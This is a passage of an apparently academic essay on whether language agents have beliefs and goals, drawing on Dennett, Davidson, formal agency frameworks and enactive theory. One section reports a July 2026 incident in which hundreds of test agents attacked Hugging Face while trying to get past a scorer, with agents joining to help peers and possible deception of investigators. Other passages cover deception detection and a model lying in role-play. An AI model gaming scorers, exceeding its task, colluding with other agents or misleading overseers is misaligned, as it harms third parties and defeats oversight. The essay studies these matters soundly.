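In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have beliefs and desires in the full sense. Their main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written life story. The software keeps a record of what the agent observes and uses a language model to judge which memories are important, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for each day. One agent's story included the aim of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they wanted to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

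Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent of this kind believes that *p* when its record contains a sentence stating that *p*, and desires that *p* when its record contains a sentence such as "You desire that *p*". These sentences count as beliefs and desires because the software and the model use the first kind as information and the second as aims, much as people use their own beliefs and desires. They then go through the leading philosophical theories and argue that nearly all of them allow such agents to have both. Theories on which belief depends on how a system tends to behave, or on how well an observer can interpret it, allow this most easily. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the agents also satisfy most versions of the stricter view that beliefs are internal representations.

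Some theories tie desire or belief to conscious experience. On one account, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system without feelings has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief normally involves certain conscious experiences as well as behaviour, which would make a language agent without experience a borderline believer at best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could be moved by duty without any pleasure, and that we could recognise the beliefs of intelligent aliens before we knew whether they were conscious.

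In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned against using words like "believes" for systems whose basic operation is to model which words are likely to follow which others. He argued that a model by itself does not judge anything to be true or false. Applied to Smallville, this suggests that the model is continuing a story about someone who wants to give a party, and that the desire belongs to the character. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that they ascribe the desire to the whole agent, and that the invitations really went out within Smallville. This answer is even stronger for the booking assistant, which, unlike a character in a novel, can charge someone 170 euros. If a story about a helpful assistant reliably controls real purchases and changes when the airline's replies change, it is hard to see what else is needed for a plan. A defender of Shanahan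 could still say that nothing in the system cares whether the traveller arrives.

Dias Ferreira objects to treating agency as a list of parts, because a system can have a model, a memory, tools and goals and still not keep to any commitment or recognise when a stored fact matters. This is a fair objection to the proposal that a sentence in the record amounts to a belief. The Smallville software retrieves only some memories on each occasion, and a sentence it never retrieves has no effect on what the agent does. The proposal therefore has to be limited to sentences the agent is disposed to use, which must be identified case by case.

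There is also experimental evidence that the reasons a model writes may not be what causes its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote out reasons for the choice that did not mention the pattern. These reasons justified the answer without being its main cause. Davidson thought only causation could distinguish a reason that merely justifies an action from the reason the agent acted on.

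### The motive in the July 2026 incident

The same gap matters for the best-documented claim so far about what a group of language agents was trying to do. About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work, rather than by a wish to steal the answers.

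The investigators' evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many agents had become convinced that their tasks were impossible, as a good number were, and wrote at length about how the scorer would judge them.

Their situation supports the same conclusion. They had already found a way to produce the codes that counted as correct answers, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. They thought they still needed a way to get past the scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained the codes. METR estimates that most of their shared activity in the day or more before the attack went into this problem.

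The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had set up no such check, and they could have passed by just handing in the codes. Their long effort makes sense as a response to the scorer they described in their reasoning, but not to the actual one. This is strong evidence that the description influenced what they did. Explaining action by beliefs and goals is useful in cases like this, where the facts about the situation don't explain the agents' behavior.

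It is harder to say whose motive it was. METR also reports that agents who arrived later recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the others and were inclined to help their "peers". Some agents sought information that only the others could use, even though the risks they took to get it were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Most of the 700 may therefore have taken part for a different reason from the one that started the attack. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have been following a learned habit of doing what other agents asked. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating this.

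The interpretation of the transcripts is also uncertain. The investigators had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warns that its summaries may be too charitable. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. Activity fell when the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, which fits the proposed motive, but many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

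Ward and colleagues' test suggests a better experiment, which is to run the agents again after telling them exactly how the scorer worked. Agents that had attacked to learn this would no longer have a reason to, while agents that had been going along with the others would presumably still join in. METR could not try this on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

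## Beliefs and goals as attributed by an observer

METR's investigators could not directly observe the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they studied what the agents wrote and did, and asked which beliefs and goals would make sense of it. Most philosophers would call this a way of finding out what the agents believed and wanted. Daniel Dennett made the bolder claim that something has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent lets people predict a great deal of what it does, and that there is nothing more to having them.

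### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the first, the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition, as an engineer does to calculate how far a strip of two metals will bend as it warms. In the second, the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed. If the strip is part of a thermostat set to 20 degrees, one can predict that the heating will come on at 18 without knowing about metals. This is quicker but riskier, since the prediction fails if the strip has rusted through.

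The intentional stance is quicker and riskier still. It has four steps:

1. Assume that the thing is rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Someone who attacks a chess computer's queen can predict, without reading the computer's code, that it will move or defend the queen.

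Stephen Stich objected that people are often irrational. A boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and hands back 11 cents. A rational seller who knew the price and the coin would have given 13, so the boy would seem to have a false belief, but it is unclear which one. He may have got the subtraction wrong, but no coherent set of beliefs makes that mistake rational. Dennett accepted that the method gives no definite answer in such cases, and concluded that there is no definite fact about what the boy believes at that moment. This conclusion is easier to accept for a mistake in giving change than for a lasting delusion, which may govern much of what a person does.

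### Patterns and noise

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that a predictor has to find a pattern in the behaviour, and that the pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. This is his answer to the concern that beliefs may seem to be convenient fictions if they are whatever a predictor finds it useful to attribute.

Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, but a faulty printer has changed nine of them. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data, even an imperfect one, is shorter than a full listing. Two people could prefer different patterns in the same picture, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and neither would have to be wrong.

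He also imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. They might foresee each sound a traveller makes when she phones to book a flight, but they would miss something if they didn't see that she could have booked it on a website or asked a friend to do it. These three ways of booking have almost nothing in common physically, but anyone who knows that she wants to be in Lisbon on Tuesday can predict that she will use one of them.

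### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett used another machine to attack the distinction between original and derived intentionality. An American vending machine goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal disc of the same size triggers that state, the state is an error. The owner then moves the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which trigger the same state. The state now indicates a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter triggers it in error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its state means depends on what people use it for.

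Most people would say that a machine's meanings are borrowed from its owners. Dennett replied that human beings are in the same position. He imagined a person who wants to hibernate for several centuries and builds a robot to protect the capsule, find energy and make its own decisions. The robot's goals come from the person's wish to survive. But natural selection built human beings to preserve their genes in much the same way, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, theirs is too.

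The argument shows that human goals have a history outside the individual. It doesn't show that they are derived in the way the meaning of ink on a page is, because that meaning depends on an interpreter and natural selection is not one. Dennett needs the further claim that there is no fact about what a state means beyond whatever biology settles about what the state is for. He accepted this for people as well as for the frog that snaps at beads, whereas Searle and Fodor thought that a person's own thoughts have definite contents even where biology leaves the matter open.

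### Finding beliefs, desires and meanings together

Donald Davidson, who held that beliefs and desires cause people's actions, concluded that an interpreter cannot discover a person's beliefs and desires one at a time.

Suppose a traveller pays 20 euros extra for a changeable ticket. If changing an ordinary ticket would cost her 100 euros, the purchase makes sense if she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she will need to, because the expected cost is 0.25 × 100 = 25 euros, more than the 20 she paid. It also makes sense if she thinks the chance is only 10 per cent but dreads the trouble as much as losing 250 euros. An observer can't tell from her choice alone whether she has a strong belief and a mild desire or a weak belief and a strong desire.

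Asking her helps only if the interpreter understands the answer. In an example of Davidson's, two people watch a ketch sail past, and one of them calls it a "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The speaker may have misjudged its position, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. To decide, the interpreter has to guess what he believes and see how the guess fits with the other things he says.

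Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, and then choose the beliefs, desires and meanings that together make the best sense of him. More than one choice may do equally well, which Davidson compared to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. But choosing between interpretations is as harmless as choosing between temperature scales only if the interpretations can be converted into one another as the scales can.

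### The thermostat that believes it is cold

The most common objection to Dennett is that his test is too easy to pass. A thermostat "believes" that the room is at 18 degrees, "wants" it to be at 20, and rationally turns on the heating. Dennett himself gives the example of a lectern, which could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there.

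Dennett rejected attributing beliefs to a lectern because doing so allows nobody to predict anything they could not predict already. He accepted that a thermostat has a few beliefs in a minimal sense, and argued that it differs from a person in degree. Its internal states are compatible with many interpretations, because the same device could also control the water level in a tank if attached to a float and a pump. If it could also see whether people were shivering, order fuel, and use information about the layout of the house, far fewer interpretations would fit. On Dennett's account, the device does not suddenly acquire real beliefs at any point as these abilities are added.

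*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the intentional stance. It describes a system only by its behaviour, meaning how likely the system is to produce each output after any history of inputs and outputs. An observer then imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions, supplies its sensor readings, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system cannot detect. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of producing success at least once there, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and is trying to succeed.

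Every system passes this test for some invented environment. For instance, any behaviour is optimal in an environment where nothing the system does affects its chance of success. McGregor and colleagues also prove that any deterministic behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour in some environment, such as one where any departure from it makes success impossible. An observer can therefore interpret the lectern as believing that it can succeed only by staying exactly where it is.

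This shows that rationality alone cannot distinguish agents from other things, but it does not refute Dennett, who also required the attribution to be useful. Attributing a belief to the lectern is not useful, because an observer has to know what the lectern will do before she can say what it believes it must do. A useful attribution is much shorter than a full record of the behaviour it predicts, like the description of the bars. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions, and suspect that a ranking would depend on the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

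Their results also support Davidson's point that beliefs and goals have to be attributed together. In a version of one of their examples, an assistant that has to get a message to a traveller sends an email, which works nine times in ten, but receives no confirmation. A second email would arrive only if the first did, whereas a text message would get through even if email is down. The assistant should send a text, because the traveller still needs the message only if email is down. One observer can say that the assistant is now certain that email is down. Another can say that it thinks email is probably working but sees no value in delivering the message twice. McGregor and colleagues prove that both kinds of description are always available for an agent without limits on its memory or reasoning. The two descriptions differ more than Fahrenheit and Celsius do, because they attribute incompatible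 beliefs to the assistant, yet the observers will always make the same predictions.

The framework also does not distinguish between beliefs that present the same thing in different ways. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the square of that number is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the jar, so an observer who considers only optimal behaviour cannot tell them apart. McGregor and colleagues suggest looking at delays and mistakes, which depend on how the agent works out its answers.

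Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also interpret the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of its environment. The observer assigns a set of probabilities to each internal state. These must change according to Bayes' theorem whenever an input arrives, and the system's outputs must be the best ones given those probabilities and some goal. This is stricter than the 2025 regulator theorem, which let an agent forget some of what it could have worked out. The beliefs need only be consistent, so the system may be quite wrong about its real environment. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation, so whether a machine is an agent can only be asked relative to a particular interpretation.

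### Where the observer draws the line

An observer also has to decide what counts as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure agency without first making four choices:

- The observer draws a boundary between agent and environment. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
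- She chooses the causal variables that determine whether an action comes from within the system. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who had devised a method for finding agents in causal models, noted that its verdict depends on this choice.
- She needs a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones, since even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have that output as its goal.
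- She decides which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but otherwise it is fixed.

What an observer finds in the booking assistant can depend on where she draws the boundary. If she draws it around the language model alone, she finds fixed weights that turn one text into another. If she also includes the file and the software, she finds a system that searches for a direct flight, learns that it is full, and changes its plan.

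Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof, and it is persuasive up to a point. However, a measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective, as measurements of velocity are. Once an observer has fixed the boundary and the other choices, whether the system meets the conditions is a matter of fact. Dependence on a frame also doesn't make all frames equally good, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one. They mention predictive power as a possible criterion, which would return them to Dennett's view. By that criterion, someone who wants to know which ticket the assistant will buy should include the file.

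### The machine that looks up every reply

The opposite objection is that good behaviour can never be enough to establish intelligence. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a team that writes down every sensible hour-long conversation and stores them in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse for an hour as well as any person, but Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all it does is search a list.

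A machine that finds all its replies in a stored list could not exist. If each of the first hundred words of a conversation could be any of just ten, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett emphasized this point. Anything that talks sensibly in the real world has to compute its replies from something far more compact, so a long and sensible conversation is good evidence that the speaker is doing more than looking up replies. Block can accept this and still object to defining belief as behaving in a certain way, because under that definition even an impossibly large list machine would have beliefs if it behaved that way.

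Another reply is that the machine's answers express the thoughts of the people who wrote them. This explains why the intentional stance would work on the machine, but it concedes Block's main point, because the explanation depends on where the answers came from and not on the machine's behaviour. A determined follower of Dennett could instead accept that the machine has beliefs. Biehl and Virgo's conditions may not exclude the machine either, since each place in the list corresponds to a whole conversation so far, and an observer could assign that place the beliefs the conversation would justify.

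The example matters in practice for detecting lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a language model's answers stored in a table. Some answers might count as deception by their effects, but a detector that examined the table's contents could not learn from known lies how to spot new ones, because the entries would have nothing in common.

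Two systems can also behave alike for as long as people check them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements. An honest agent reports what it believes, while another agent gives whatever answer its human evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both agents get perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct.

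This case is less damaging to Dennett's view than Block's machine is, because the two agents would behave differently if the evaluators were fooled. Dennett based attributions on everything a system is disposed to do, including in situations that never arise. But an observer who has seen only the training has no grounds for choosing between two very different sets of goals.

### One number behind sixteen answers

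Whether the stance works on language models is partly an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) test it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reason that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about it.

They used three tasks, with 500 cases each. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease from facts such as age and blood pressure history. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

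For every case, they asked each model 16 questions. Three were about probability: one asked for a number, one for a verdict from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a range. The other 13 were decisions. One simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 presented four decision problems in three different forms:

| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: gain if true, against a loss of 1 if false | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm |
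|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

The forms in each row are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. At a probability of 10 per cent, for example, the third bet has an average return of 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so it is worth taking at any higher probability.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. They assume that the probability *P* of the model's choosing to act rises with *z* according to

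ln[ *P* / (1 − *P*) ] = *α* + *β* ln[ *z* / (1 − *z*) ],

where *α* and *β* are constants for each question. The ratio −*α*/*β* fixes the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and a larger *β* makes the change from one choice to the other more abrupt. Suppose that this happens at *z* = 0.2 and that *β* is 3. Then the model acts about 8 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1, and about 83 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3. The stated probability keeps *z* on a meaningful scale, because Smolin and Wilder assume that it equals *z* on average.

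The restriction to a simple rising curve matters because a formula with enough freedom could encode any pattern of answers in a single number, just as McGregor and colleagues' observer can always invent a suitable environment.

They estimated the constants from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

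The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and included Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek V3.2. A single number generally predicted the answers of more capable models better. Weaker models' tendency to act rose only loosely with *z*, while the strongest models nearly always acted once *z* passed a fixed threshold. The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This gap largely disappeared in the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder checked for it. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers.

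Smolin and Wilder also estimated the constants from two of the tasks and two of the three forms of question, and could then accurately predict the strongest models' decisions in the remaining task and form. A program that had only learned which patients tend to get which answers could not do this.

However, Smolin and Wilder could use only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all 16 questions. Llama 3.1 70B did so for just 63 per cent of the Werewolf games, so its results may overstate how well it did. A larger problem is that a very simple program, not much more sophisticated than a thermostat, could pass the same test. A calculator could turn each patient's details into a risk score, report the score when asked, and compare it with the threshold in each question. Its answers would be perfectly predictable from that one number. So the test measures whether a system's answers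 fit together, which doesn't require much sophistication. The language models differ from the calculator because they passed in three unrelated fields, working from ordinary text, without anyone having programmed a score. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

The questions also avoided Davidson's problem by stating the payoffs. This specified what the model should aim for, so only its belief had to be inferred. The results therefore better support attributing beliefs to these models than attributing desires.

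### When the belief changes with the context

Smolin and Wilder asked many questions about the same description, but the apparent belief may change if the context does. In a further experiment, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each task, five times per case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict those given after another, but not as well as answers given after the same piece of reasoning. So it can matter whether an observer attributes a belief to the model in general or to one run of it.

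Smith and colleagues found larger shifts in Google's 2025 models. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it generally kept claiming to be Qwen even when they tried to persuade it otherwise. It did not persist in the same way when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, so they infer that the first instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. In other tests, the prompt cast Gemini as a character with something to hide, such as a Secret Service guard whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini lied to the President, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers then told it to stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it nearly always said that it was Gemini.

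If the model knew that it was writing fiction, it was no more lying to the President than an actor lies by speaking his lines. An observer who attributes the character's beliefs to the model will correctly predict what it says next in the scene, but not what it says after the scene ends. For Dennett, the better attribution predicts what the model says both during the scene and afterwards.

A change of belief isn't irrational in itself. A model has few ways of knowing its own name, and the text its operator supplies is fairly good evidence. Smith and colleagues also found that most of the models they asked considered the Qwen instruction much more plausible than the dramatic scenarios. If models believe plausible claims and merely act out implausible ones, their beliefs respond to evidence roughly as rational beliefs should. But asking a model whether a scenario is plausible may itself make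 it suspicious, so its answer is a poor guide to what it assumed before being asked.

Smith and colleagues point out that animals are easier to interpret because their goals are seldom in doubt. A hungry dog wants food, so where it looks for food shows where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. In conversation, the model does almost nothing except talk, so there may be no action to compare with its words. An agent such as the booking assistant provides more evidence because it also acts. If it says that Tuesday's flight is full and then buys a ticket for that flight, the purchase is evidence about what it believed.

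### From useful attribution to real agency

Christian List accepts much of Dennett's method but rejects the conclusion that agency depends largely on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Physicists believe gravity is real because they need it to explain how things move. Similarly, if nobody can explain what a system does without attributing beliefs and goals to it, that is a good reason to think it really has them. List extends this reasoning to free will, arguing that a system has it if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and whose intentions make a difference to what it does.

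This deals with Block's machine better than Dennett's definition does. A conversation with the machine would be strong evidence that it had beliefs, but the evidence would be misleading, and anyone who opened the machine and found the list could say so.

List excludes thermostats and chess computers because people can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. A chess computer, for example, can be described as a device that follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. This kind of explanation works for a thermostat but is doubtful for a strong chess program. Nobody can write out the program's rule for every position, and the practical way to state the rule is to say that the program picks the move that scores best by its own standard. List notes this objection in passing. If non-intentional explanations have to be *practically* available, his test seems to count the chess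 program as an agent.

List also says that the case for agency would hold for an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations of it are practically infeasible. Complexity is not enough, since a thunderstorm is also too complicated to follow molecule by molecule, and attributing desires to it does not improve anyone's predictions. The intentional explanation also has to work. What is feasible also depends on the state of research. If engineers learned to explain every purchase the booking assistant makes from its circuits, attributing beliefs and goals to it would no longer be indispensable, although the assistant would not have changed. List can reply that only the evidence would have changed, but then he needs to explain what it was evidence of. His definitions of beliefs as representations of how things are, and of desires as representations of how they should be, seem to begin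 that explanation. They also make it relevant to check inside the system for such representations, as researchers did with the Othello and Sokoban networks.

The comparison with gravity has another weakness. Physicists accept gravity partly because no rival theory predicts as well, whereas McGregor and colleagues show that very different beliefs and goals can predict exactly the same behaviour. Successful prediction may therefore be good evidence that a system has *some* beliefs and goals without showing which ones. Smolin and Wilder show that attributing beliefs to current language models is useful, but they did not compare it with the best available explanation in terms of a model's internal workings, so nobody yet knows whether it is indispensable.

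## What makes an agent's goals its own

A goal that helps an observer predict a system well may belong to someone else. The booking assistant works towards getting a traveller to Lisbon on Tuesday, but she is the one who misses the conference if it fails. On the enactive approach, a system has goals of its own only if its own activity keeps it in existence, so that it has something to lose. Its supporters take a bacterium as their simplest clear example of an agent, and those who have examined language models have so far concluded that the models are not agents.

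### Why sugar is good for a bacterium

The argument gets from staying alive to meaning in four steps:

1. A bacterium's membrane and enzymes keep breaking down, so it has to keep rebuilding them. Unlike a stone, it can't last by doing nothing.
2. Rebuilding takes sugar, and certain poisons disrupt it. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching.
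3. The bacterium acts on this difference by swimming towards sugar and away from poison.
4. Its surroundings therefore have a meaning for it, since sugar is food and not merely a kind of molecule.

The first step relies on the idea of organisational closure, which means that the parts of a system produce the conditions for one another. A bacterium's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting apart. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) call this operational closure, and require every process in the network to enable at least one other and depend on at least one other. The network is also precarious, because each process would break down without the rest. The philosopher Hans Jonas connected this with purpose in 1968. He wrote that "to be" is an intrinsic goal for a metabolism, since it continues only as long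 as it does what it has to do.

The third step needs more than survival. Two bacteria that each have enough energy for ten minutes are equally well off at that moment, even if one is drifting towards sugar and the other away from it. To respond differently, they have to be sensitive to where they are heading. Ezequiel Di Paolo called this sensitivity adaptivity in 2005. An adaptive system can detect when it is approaching the limits of its viability and turn back before it reaches them. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) explains that, for Di Paolo, a system either produces itself or does not, whereas adaptivity comes in degrees. A cell could in principle rebuild itself without being adaptive, and it would last until something destroyed it.

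In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a troubling ambiguity in how enactive writers define value and normativity. The word "good" in the second step may be an example, since it could mean only that sugar helps the bacterium last. In that sense, wax is good for a candle flame, whose heat melts the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks the wax means anything to the flame. The flame helps sustain itself but does not regulate how it gets its wax, while a thermostat regulates temperature but does not maintain itself. Enactive writers claim that self-maintenance and regulation produce meaning only in combination. The combination gives the bacterium a standard of success that does not depend on an observer, but whether the bacterium cares about meeting that standard is a further question.

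### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), proposed three conditions for being an agent. They call them individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. Hooks and screws hold a clock together, but people decide what belongs to it, because they want to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent can't get its boundary from an observer. The observer is an individual too, so she would need another observer to draw her boundary, and so on without end. So some individuals must mark themselves off, but not necessarily every agent, because an observer who had drawn her own boundary could then draw one around a machine.

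Interactional asymmetry requires the agent to be the source of what it does. One might suppose that the source is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts even though the wind carries it. One might instead measure which side has more influence on the other. However, a diver's descent from a cliff is almost the same physically as the descent of someone who fell. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causing the whole movement:

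d*S*/d*t* = *F*ₚ(*S*,*E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*ₚ(*S*,*E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *p* stands for some of the conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on the states of both. The third is not, because the agent's state can change *p* at certain times. When the diver pushes off, her muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. The environment can also change such conditions, as when a gust blows someone off the cliff, but an agent does so repeatedly and systematically.

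Normativity requires the agent to regulate its behaviour by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from within her body, but it does not answer to any norm of hers, so it isn't an action. Barandiaran and colleagues compare five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
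| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell that water or sugar enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother pulls close to warm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the three conditions, only the bacterium is acting, not the kitten. Tomczyk reports Fred Cummins's objection that the result for the kitten depends on treating it as separate from its mother. If an observer treats the family as one system, the kitten's movement comes from inside that system and serves its needs, so the family is an agent. Tomczyk accepts this and concludes that agents can overlap, and that a person and the tool they are using may together form another agent. She also notes that none of the conditions mentions being alive. But if observers can choose this freely among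 boundaries, it is harder to say that agents draw their own.

### Applying the conditions to language models

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the same conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. It concludes that the models fail two conditions and only partly meet the third.

*Individuality.* A language model does not produce or maintain itself; engineers do. Its own activity does not affect it, since a conversation leaves its weights unchanged. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform this text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

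*Normativity.* Nothing in the model decays if it gives a bad answer. Engineers supplied the formula that scored its errors during training, and that formula plays no part in how the model runs afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that a model can often find a mistake in its answer when asked to, but not unprompted. This evidence is weaker now, because models that write out their reasoning before answering often correct themselves along the way. Their main point still holds, because training made one answer count as better than another. They describe the models' behaviour as "purpose-structured", because the models learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps the output within limits that people accept.

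*Interactional asymmetry.* A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then produces one word after another. But each word becomes part of the input for the next, and an agent with memory and tools can also change the situation it will respond to later. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to something that rolls downhill while reshaping the slope. Dias Ferreira observes that most language agents in 2026 still start work in response to a prompt, a schedule or another trigger. This may matter little, since many people also start their working day in response to a trigger, such as an alarm clock.

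The booking assistant gets similar results. A company maintains it, and a ticket for the wrong day costs the traveller money but doesn't damage the assistant. It does better on asymmetry, because it searches for flights and changes its plan when it finds that one is full.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", an automaton that can take part in a conversation without having purposes. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) also denies that language models are true linguistic agents, and argues that people therefore do more to keep the conversation going than they would with another person.

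### Goals that come from habits

If an agent needed a metabolism to have goals of its own, engineers would have to build something very like a living cell. In 2003, Di Paolo proposed looking for self-maintenance in a robot's behaviour instead of its body. Kiverstein and colleagues call this sensorimotor autonomy. A robot has it if its patterns of sensing and moving sustain one another and would fade if it stopped repeating them.

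Suppose a robot records how it moved at each sensor reading and tends to move that way again when the reading recurs. Each record grows stronger with use and fades without it. If the robot happens to circle a lamp, circling brings back the same readings. These prompt the same movements, and repeating the movements strengthens the records. Circling becomes a habit that persists because the robot keeps doing it. If someone moves the lamp, the habit may die out, so in a sense finding the lamp again would be a success. Egbert and Barandiaran simulated habits of roughly this kind in 2014.

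Barandiaran and Almendros think that human goals arise in a similar way, from a much larger network of habits. A philosopher, for example, wants to write a good paper because doing so is part of who she has become through her past activity. Her goal serves this identity, which she maintains by acting, and it may do nothing for her metabolism.

This proposal has an advantage over rewarding a robot for circling lamps, because the engineer decides only how fast records fade, not which habits form. But a habit's persistence is a weak basis for calling it a goal. A smoker's habit also sustains itself, yet when she tries to quit, few people would say that smoking is her goal and quitting is a disturbance. Whether smoking is her goal depends on how the habit fits with everything else she does and wants. A robot with only one habit does and wants nothing else, so it isn't clear whether circling the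 lamp is its goal or only a behavior that tends to continue.

### Whether free energy captures relevance

Enactive writers have often described autonomy in words, and some researchers hope that the free energy principle will supply the mathematics. According to this principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, organisms stay within the states typical of their kind by minimising a quantity called free energy:

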